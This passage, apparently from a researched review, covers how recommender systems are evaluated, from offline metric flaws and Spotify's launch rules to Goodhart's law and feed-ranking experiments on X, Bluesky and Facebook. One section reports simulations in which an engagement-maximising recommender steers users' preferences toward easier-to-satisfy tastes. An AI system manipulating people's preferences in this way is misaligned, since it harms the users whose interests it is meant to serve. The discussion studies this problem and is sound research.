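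The first study also documents specific errors. The code for one method chose the best training round separately for each metric by looking at the test data, which is like seeing exam questions in advance. Another method, SpectralCF, had a recall 50% higher than the best simple method on the data split that its creators supplied. Popular films dominated that test set much more than they would in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, SpectralCF scored below a list of the most popular films on five of six measures. On Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, a list of the most popular products beat every personalised method in the comparison. Its hit rate at 5 was 0.54, against 0.42 for the neural method under review.

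These errors can spread because a method that wins a published comparison becomes the one later papers have to beat. Several papers used a method called neural collaborative filtering as a state-of-the-art baseline. Yet simple methods outperformed it on one of its two original datasets, and a standard linear method outperformed it on the other. Researchers who beat it had therefore not shown much progress, but their models could become the next baselines.

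### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 50 papers from a section of the field's main conference that is devoted to making results repeatable. They conclude that this work has made research more transparent and better documented, with more shared code and data, but has done little to broaden the methods researchers use to evaluate recommenders. Of the 50 papers, 29 did not report how they split their data. Random splits were the most common kind reported, in 11 papers. Sixteen of the 50 mainly introduce datasets or tools, so some may have had less reason to describe a split. Most of the papers measured accuracy with nDCG or recall, and few measured diversity or fairness.

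Said and colleagues are more critical, pointing out that software packages running the same algorithm sometimes differ by more than the improvements that new papers report. Their paper is deliberately provocative and presents no new measurements, but the review by Said and Bellogín supports its claim that habits have changed slowly.

Language models add another problem, because their training text may include the public datasets that researchers later use to test them. A model that has memorised parts of MovieLens can appear to predict people's taste when it is partly reproducing ratings from its training data. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) reports that this leakage substantially inflates scores when the leaked data comes from the same domain as the test. Systems that combined a language model with patterns in users' behaviour were less susceptible than those that used a language model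 alone.

### From an offline score to a live result

Companies can check whether the version that scores best offline also does well with real users. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) ran such a test at the German online retailer OTTO. They trained a single model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They randomly divided shoppers into five groups, gave each group a different balance and recorded about 26.5 million impressions over two weeks.

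The main offline metric was recall at 20, the share of clicked items that the model had placed in its top 20. When recall rose 1%, the rate of clicks on recommendations rose 0.9%, but the share of clicks that led to an order fell 0.2%. The extra clicks outweighed the lower conversion rate, so total sales rose.

The offline metric therefore predicted one live result well but predicted the wrong direction for another. Evaluators have to choose which live result an offline metric should predict before they can judge how good it is. The experiment also compared five settings of one model, so it doesn't show that recall could identify the better of two unrelated models.

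Live metrics also have weaknesses. In Bauer, Said and Zangerle's *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, the report of a 2024 seminar, Bart Goethals (University of Antwerp and the company Froomle) notes that click-through rates often reflect only short-term behaviour and don't always match the operator's actual goal, such as revenue. Because recommendations may fill only one box on a website, their effect on that wider goal can be hard to measure.

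### Guardrails and the launch decision

A standard rule can replace some of the negotiation over conflicting A/B results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses to recommend whether a team should launch a change. The rule gives each metric one or more roles. The table uses the paper's example of an experiment meant to increase music listening.

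| Role | Example | What the test must show |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one success metric clearly improves |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | No fall beyond a set margin |
| Deterioration | Share of users whose app crashes | No clear change for the worse |
| Quality | Sizes of the two test groups | The experiment ran as planned |

The podcast guardrail exists because people might listen to more music by giving up podcasts. Success and guardrail metrics also count as deterioration metrics, so a clear fall in any of them blocks the launch.

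The margin is a choice about how much harm to accept. If a company allows podcast listening to fall by up to 1% per launch, ten changes that each reduce it by 0.5% could all pass and leave it about 5% lower. The extra check for deterioration would catch some of these falls, but a test can miss small ones.

Schultzberg and colleagues explain that a company can require every experiment to show that important company metrics have not suffered, while each team chooses its own success metrics. This lets the company steer many teams without telling them what to build. A team may decide to make people's recommendations more varied, but the change won't launch if it reduces listening time too much. An alternative is to combine all the metrics into one "overall evaluation criterion". This removes conflicting results, but designing one takes prolonged research and broad agreement inside the company,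 and a complicated formula can leave experimenters unable to understand their own results.

The statistical rules also affect what gets launched. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, applied the decision rule to 1,296 Spotify experiments containing 1,840 comparisons. A typical experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. Each additional success metric gives a useless change another chance to look successful by luck, so statisticians often require stronger evidence when there are several. On the same data and metrics, 32.3% of the comparisons passed without any correction, and 23.1% passed with a simple one called Bonferroni. The correction therefore held back more than a quarter of the changes that would otherwise have passed.

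Spotify's platform offers only the Bonferroni correction, although other methods would let more changes pass. Schultzberg defends this partly because it gives every metric a range of plausible effects that engineers and product managers can read in the same way. According to the earlier paper, companies like Spotify need standard rules so that non-statisticians can evaluate product changes safely. People without statistical training therefore already take part in launch decisions, using rules and a display that specialists designed. However, these people are employees, and the company can still choose which metrics are mandatory.

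### When the protected metric is the company's own goal

The company's interests can enter through those mandatory metrics. Burke and colleagues assume that an operator will already have defined metrics for the value it expects from a recommender and optimised the system to meet them. They quote a help page where Spotify says it puts listener satisfaction first but that "commercial considerations", such as the cost of content, may influence recommendations. They describe this degree of openness as rare. The page does not specify how much weight those considerations carry.

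Court cases have begun to examine how social media companies judge their own features. In August 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in a trial of four states' claims against its parent company, Meta. The states allege that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children and lied to the public about the risks (Ruwitch, 2026, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*). A lawyer for the states stressed how few people used a feature meant to encourage young users to take breaks, and Mosseri objected to that emphasis (Associated Press, 2026, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*).

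Teenagers may not want to be told to stop, so low use does not prove that a metric goal held the feature back. But break reminders are difficult for any company that protects time spent, because a reminder that works reduces time in the app. Under a launch rule like Spotify's, with minutes of use as a guardrail, a reminder could fail that check because it worked well, and would pass if nobody noticed it.

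## Why optimising a measurable substitute departs from what people value

A company that protects minutes of use treats them as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Every recommender needs proxies, because server logs don't record whether time spent in an app was worthwhile. But a proxy can track its target closely across a whole collection of items and still track it poorly among the few that a recommender ranks highest.

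### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, gave the adage a precise form by splitting the measure M into the goal G and a discrepancy ξ:

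M = G + ξ

They keep only the options with the highest M and find that how closely M still follows the goal G among them depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a bell curve, the correlation among these top options weakens, but extremely slowly. When extreme discrepancies are more common, raising M can stop improving G, which they call the weak form of the law. In the strong form, extreme values are much more common in the discrepancy than in the goal, and raising M further makes G worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, where the goal has the more extreme values and optimisation keeps helping.

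Suppose a service has 1,000 videos. For 990 of them, the engagement and benefit scores are equal and spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other ten are clickbait, with a benefit of 0 and an engagement score of 20. The correlation between engagement and benefit is about 0.8. Picking the 500 most engaging videos raises the average benefit from about 5 to 7.4, but picking the ten most engaging lowers it to 0, because all ten are clickbait.

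El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be when the discrepancy between measure and goal has many extreme values. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than the top 49% of options may already backfire. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Feeds are about that selective, since X's software gathers roughly 1,700 posts and a viewer may read 20. If measure and goal follow bell curves instead, a correlation of only 0.2 would still make the top 1% of posts better than average by about half a standard deviation. One can therefore infer little about the top of a feed from a single correlation over all items.

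Some evidence about the posts with the highest reach comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which combines public and leaked documents with a workshop attended by staff from seven platforms. It cites an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, in which users called posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often.

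El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is not true of clickbait. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and constructs a case where maximising the measure minimises the goal. The formula also leaves out people who respond to the metric. In 2019, Facebook found that foreign administrators, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost content that had already drawn high engagement. Non-experts who helped design metrics in later workshops also worried about this.

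### Values left out of the objective

A proxy can also fail because it leaves out things people value, even if it measures everything it includes perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, but because attention and screen space are limited, their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers put only the first two in the objective, so the system maximises those. They could also have measured diversity with some effort, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table starts from a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, using made-up starting numbers.

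| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the total rise together, so early tests would look good. After the total peaks, the proxy can only grow by taking resources from the two omitted values, and the loss in those values outweighs the gain.

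Their general theorem is harsher. Name any level of total value, however low. If an omitted value can fall far enough, maximising the proxy will end at or below that level. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The objective stays fixed and omits at least one thing people value.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.
- The values compete, so raising one indefinitely means lowering another.
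- A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad overall.
- At least one omitted value has a very low minimum, or none.

If none of the amounts in the recommender example can go below zero, the example doesn't meet the last condition, and the damage stops at 14.14. Real feeds have limits too, because users can leave. The unlimited fall is therefore a property of the general model. The more useful warning is that early gains can turn into losses while the metric keeps improving.

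Companies also change their objectives, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can prevent the loss. In their model, a person repeatedly checks the state of the world and switches the objective to whatever would now add the most value for the resources it uses. Each step then improves the total, as long as the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the checks. In the table, that person would step in at 20, and would have to notice that diversity and well-being were falling while the proxy was still rising. Users and creators might notice some of these losses before engineers do, although individual members may not see a decline across a whole community.

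### Longer sessions with less benefit

Time spent is also a flawed measure because people do not always do what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two selves. The impulsive self, "system 1", moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The deliberate self, "system 2", weighs the whole visit and decides whether to open the app at all, but it can end a session only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. The paper compares this to eating crisps at a party, where a host who sees an empty bowl may refill it when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

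In the model, the deliberate self still wants more after each item with probability q, and an item hooks the impulsive self with probability p. Each item is worth v on average while the deliberate self is interested, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else.

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the deliberate self wants, and the second covers the overrun. In the table, v is 2 and W is 1.

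| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one user gains nothing and the other gains 10. An A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants to benefit its users, so the mistake comes from treating behaviour as preference, and changing the business model would not fix it.

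If p rises any further, the net benefit turns negative and the deliberate self stops opening the app. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. This is one argument for tracking retention, since the deliberate self decides whether to come back. But in the basic model the user comes back whether the benefit is 5 or 1, so retention doesn't fall until the benefit is gone. Real users differ, and some would quit earlier, so retention is more informative in practice.

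If more compulsive content is also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together before they diverge. The model can't show whether a real platform has reached that point, and it assumes that users judge the value of a visit correctly on average. Someone who always underestimates the overrun could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. Field experiments that compare engagement with what people say they want give more direct evidence.

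### When recommendations change the preferences

The discussion so far has treated the user's deliberate preferences as fixed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, consider a recommender that changes them. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to move people towards the easier ones. Ordinary engagement metrics would count this as success even if the system had completely replaced a user's preferences.

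Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to compare a recommender that maximised engagement over the whole interaction with one that maximised it only at the next step. The long-term recommender scored higher on the preferences users had at each moment (7.49 against 5.71), but much lower on the preferences they started with (−0.08 against 1.99). A third recommender was trained to also do well on users' starting preferences and on the preferences they would have developed if recommendations had been random. It scored 5.28 on current preferences and 6.21 on starting preferences.

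The simulation shows that an incentive to steer users' tastes can take effect, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues gave the simulated users regions of taste where their choices were more predictable, so that the system would benefit from steering them there. They noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful steering happens in practice. The measures used to judge steering are also debatable, because people often change their tastes for good reasons. Someone who has learned to enjoy opera would not want a system to rely on her playlist from last year. A satisfaction survey doesn't settle the matter either, because people answer it after their preferences have changed.

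### Checking what a metric measures

Measurement specialists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a metric measures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the kinds of evidence that bear on it. For time spent as a measure of benefit to the user, they would be:

- **Content:** whether the metric covers the whole concept. Time spent leaves out what people learned and how they felt afterwards.
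- **Criterion:** whether it agrees with an outside standard, such as people's later judgment of whether the time was well spent.
- **Convergent:** whether it rises and falls with other measures of benefit.
- **Discriminant:** whether it stays unrelated to different things, such as compulsive use.

A metric also needs to be reliable. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) argues that a measure of popularity bias should not change much when one very popular item enters or leaves a short list.

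Stray and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 32 values, grouped under six themes, from earlier lists and a workshop of mostly US-based experts. Clicks and viewing time are fairly direct signs of entertainment, but it is much less clear what a platform should count to measure inspiration, belonging, liberty, duty or tradition. Stray and colleagues suggest possible indicators for every value, but they also list better measurement as an open problem. Most of the values have no metric as widely accepted as nDCG is for accuracy. Better measurement can also conflict with other values on the list, as when a platform would have to infer someone's illness to know whether it was helping her.

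*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually thorough validity study from Meta. To find a survey question that would predict whether people return, the researchers asked viewers how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Eight people first talked through how they understood the question, and the full survey then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers correlated with those to two older questions: whether the video was worth the viewer's time (0.63) and whether it matched their interests (0.58). Both correlations should be treated with some caution, because each lies outside the confidence interval printed beside it. Adding the new answer to a prediction model raised its accuracy on next-day return from 78% to 83%, while neither older question helped significantly.

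The new question is therefore a good predictor of whether people return, but returning doesn't show that they benefited. A viewer may correctly expect to go back to videos she regrets watching. "Worth your time" may be closer to what users value, even though it failed this test. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 15-day Facebook test in 2020 that used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%.

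### The case for counting behaviour

A serious practical drawback of surveys is that very few people answer them, whereas every view produces behavioural data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those get a click, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question also appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it.

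Survey answers also depend on wording. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found that answers differed greatly between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5. Broader surveys are often too noisy to guide decisions. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions", their general well-being was no different from that of a group without the change.

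Behaviour is in one respect harder to fake than a survey answer, because watching a ten-minute video takes ten minutes and ticking a box takes a second. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that people still manipulate engagement metrics, and a small share of users produces most engagement. A random survey avoids part of this problem because the platform chooses whom to ask.

Engagement ranking also seems to give people something they come back for. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. In experiments in 2020, such feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and increased the share of untrustworthy content by 70% and 20%, respectively. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of engagement ranking, because the ranked feeds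 also used quality signals, and the two-selves model explains why extra time alone is weak evidence of what people value. Still, a chronological feed is not a neutral standard of what people value either.

### Retention, quality signals and predicted survey answers

Most large platforms now combine engagement with other signals, such as quality scores, which rate an item independently of who is viewing it. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. When Facebook instead removed some quality signals for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, launch tests typically run for one or two weeks, which would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

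Another approach is to train a model on the few survey answers and use it to predict everyone else's. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this, and one reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer version. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, trains a small model on the answers and adds its prediction to the value model. Of the videos that Meta's older rules identified as matching someone's interests, 48.3% did. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it identifies still don't match. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ones fell 6.84% and engagement rose 5.2%.

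Meta's survey model still depends on behavioural data, because it takes the main model's predictions of actions such as likes and shares as inputs. It therefore partly reweights the same signals, but people's survey answers determine how much each signal counts, which is an advantage over relying on an engineer's guess. Respondents have no say, however, in which question they are asked or how much weight the prediction gets in the ranking.

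Other recent tests found smaller effects. Li and colleagues trained Kuaishou's ranking model on questionnaire answers and compared it with the existing system for a week. In one of two settings, "satisfied" answers rose 0.93%, watch time rose 0.56% and a seven-day retention measure rose 0.04%. In a 14-day test, Bakhshi and colleagues used predictions of whether users intended to return. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03% (±0.026), while "not interested" feedback fell 2.6%. The longest test, in *SaFRO* (2026), ran for 60 days on 10% of Kuaishou's search traffic. A ranking method that took satisfaction into account kept more users than one optimised for engagement, and the gap widened during the test.

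Engagement or retention improved in all of these tests. Survey answers and complaint rates also improved in the tests that reported them. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that this approach can resolve long-standing trade-offs between growth and responsibility. The published results show that platforms could still make changes that served both aims. But companies are more likely to launch and publicise a change when it also helps the business, so these results provide little evidence about what a company does when the two aims conflict.

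## What field experiments show when the ranking objective is changed

Independent researchers have no product to promote, but they can't edit a platform's code. Most therefore use a browser extension, a small program that intercepts the posts a platform sends a user and can rearrange them before they appear. Others compare two feeds that a platform already offers, or build their own feed on an open network such as Bluesky.

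These methods differ in how much they change at once. When an X user switches from the "For You" tab to the "Following" tab, the order changes and posts from accounts she doesn't follow disappear. Any difference in how the two tabs affect her could come from either change. A test that keeps the same posts and sorts them by a different rule better isolates the effect of the order.

### Engagement ranking against chronological order

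*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement-ranked and chronological feeds for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the participant about each one.

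Tweets selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. (By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.) The engagement-ranked tweets also showed more hostility between political camps (0.24), and participants felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17).

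Participants wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), and among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (0.18). Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, behaviour and deliberate preference therefore conflicted, which is possible under the two-selves model.

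William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built their own engagement feed on Bluesky, which lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

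Brady's third feed ranked constructive posts higher, and ranked very frequent posters and posts that were probably toxic lower. It exposed people to less outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Because the feed changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not carry over to other platforms.

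Whether such feeds change opinions is harder to establish. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. About three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

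Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions on policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party.

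Gauthier and colleagues also compared the content of the two feeds. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a later audit of X, reports that toxic content was 39% more common in "For You" than in "Following", and polarising content 32%. It also found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning posts even for left-leaning users.

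All these comparisons between X's tabs measure the combined effect of several differences, including the engagement weights, the posts from strangers and the filters. They show that the combination matters, but not how much of the effect comes from the objective.

### Re-sorting the same posts

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated preference, keeping the ten that each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. These lists contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed and were less partisan, but mostly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

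Part of the drop in anger would have occurred even if the ten tweets had been picked at random, because about half of the tweets came from the calmer chronological feed. The change in happiness is better evidence that the sorting rule mattered. The engagement tweets had made readers happier than the chronological ones, so a random mix would have lowered happiness, but the preferred tweets raised it.

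Participants could only answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like a given one, so many tweets must have tied. Milli and colleagues first broke the ties at random. When they instead broke them in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, the lists contained much less of that hostility and no longer gave people extra content from their own side. Anyone who builds a feed from users' stated wishes therefore has to make some choices that users weren't asked about. Nobody used these lists as a live feed, and a platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

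*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed live feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

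Participants used their normal feeds for three days, and then the extension pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week. This group's exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% compared with a control group. Their warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 2.1 points higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts. Exposure rose by 23%, and warmth fell by 2.5 points (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. Anger and sadness while reading also changed by about four to five points, but a survey after the experiment showed no such change.

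Only the experiment that pushed posts down kept the set of candidate posts fixed, because the other one brought in hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Even in that experiment, the researchers in effect added one large negative weight to a list that X had already ranked for engagement, so X's objective stayed in place. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general got more than other posts. An engagement ranking may therefore place hostile posts higher partly because they are political.

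The effect on engagement is less certain. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change, though likes moved in the expected direction in both experiments. The Decoder's article on the study reports that people with the cleaner feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest experiment of this kind ran simultaneously on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months from September 2024. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users to a control group or one of five alternative rankings. Three of the rankings had won a contest among researchers, and the team chose the other two. Those two use the same software to score posts for "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, but one also subtracts points for qualities such as insults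 and moral outrage. Because they differ only in these weights, the five rankings arguably represent four designs.

The table compares each ranking with the control group. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns give the change in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it does to the feed | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
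|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reorders posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reorders posts | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
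| Add News | Inserts up to 15% news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is statistically significant but tiny. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one averaged about 40 points and narrowed by about 1.5, a change that is not statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. About half of the fall in polarisation came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. People also trusted others slightly more but reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

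Only the first two rankings kept the same posts and changed just their order. Together they lowered polarisation by 0.029 standard deviations, which is also not statistically significant at the 5% level. Readers' attitudes changed very little even though both rankings reordered their feeds substantially, moving the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

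The paper's headline figures for time spent are a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.32 on X. The paper presents these as results for all five rankings, but they almost exactly match the combined results of the two bridging rankings. A simple average of all five gives −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. Stray and colleagues are right that a less polarising feed does not have to reduce engagement, since two of the rankings clearly increased time on X, but another clearly reduced it.

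The extension could not change feeds in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that adopted these rankings might see larger effects. Participants had used the new rankings for only three to four months by the final survey, which 3,739 people answered. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 points as similar to Piccardi's 2.1, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, not the gap in warmth between the two parties.

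### A feed made for an experiment

Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues created their own feed, which gave them more control. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 people first voted on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers used five different rules to choose which posts each person saw.

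Choosing posts that the reader's own political side approved of led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. Choosing posts that both liberals and conservatives approved of brought the two sides closer together in some cases. Choosing posts expected to improve the accuracy of the group's judgments did improve it.

Every feed drew on the same posts, so the sorting rule is the only plausible explanation for the differences. This control makes the setup less realistic, because reading three posts in a survey is very different from spending months with a feed full of people the user chose to follow.

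Readers also gave higher ratings for insight to the feeds that misled them most. If Burton's team had asked readers to pick the ranking that felt most informative, the readers might well have picked the worst one for accuracy. This is a problem for any plan to validate a metric by asking users for their impressions of a feed.

### Angry replies on X

The experiments described so far mostly add a new rule to a platform's ranking or compare two whole feeds. Evidence about the platform's own weights is rarer. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The researchers collected each user's "For You" and "Following" feeds and asked about personal values such as tolerance and openness to change.

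404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts reflected people's values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Epstein traces this mainly to replies. People often replied to posts that went against their values, and X then showed them more such posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seem to have had a disproportionate influence. This fits the weights Twitter published in 2023, which counted one reply as much as 27 likes. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

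This was an observational study, so it can't prove that the reply weight caused the mismatch. That explanation gained some support in August 2026, when Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He said X had therefore given that predictor "a 15x boost" on posts by friends, which had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the code that X published that month, the reply weight for friends' posts rises only fourfold, from 5 to 20, so Bier may have meant an increase of 15 points.

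If Bier is right, changing one term in the value model greatly changed what people saw. But Bier gave no underlying figures and did not say how X measured ragebait or whether anything else changed that month. The claim also seems to conflict with the simulation by Li and Gao, in which new weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts. Both could be correct, since they concern different kinds of content. X's change also made the weight depend on the relationship between viewer and author, which is impossible with a single reply weight for everyone.

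### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

Academics working with Meta ran several large experiments during the 2020 US election. One replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Others reduced reshared posts, showed people less content from like-minded sources or removed political adverts. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. The chronological feed changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, so its null result can't be explained by the change being too small for users to notice.

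One explanation is that the experiments changed the wrong thing. A chronological feed drops the engagement objective, but it doesn't specifically remove hostile posts, and on Facebook it increased untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and removed nearly all of them from view. Stray argues similarly in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, published by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, that Meta's experiments showed people more posts from the other side in general, not posts chosen to reduce division between the sides.

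Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. People follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them after it is switched off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off would then miss much of its earlier influence. This fits their results for political opinions, but it can't explain the null result for affective polarisation, which didn't change on X even when people switched the algorithm on.

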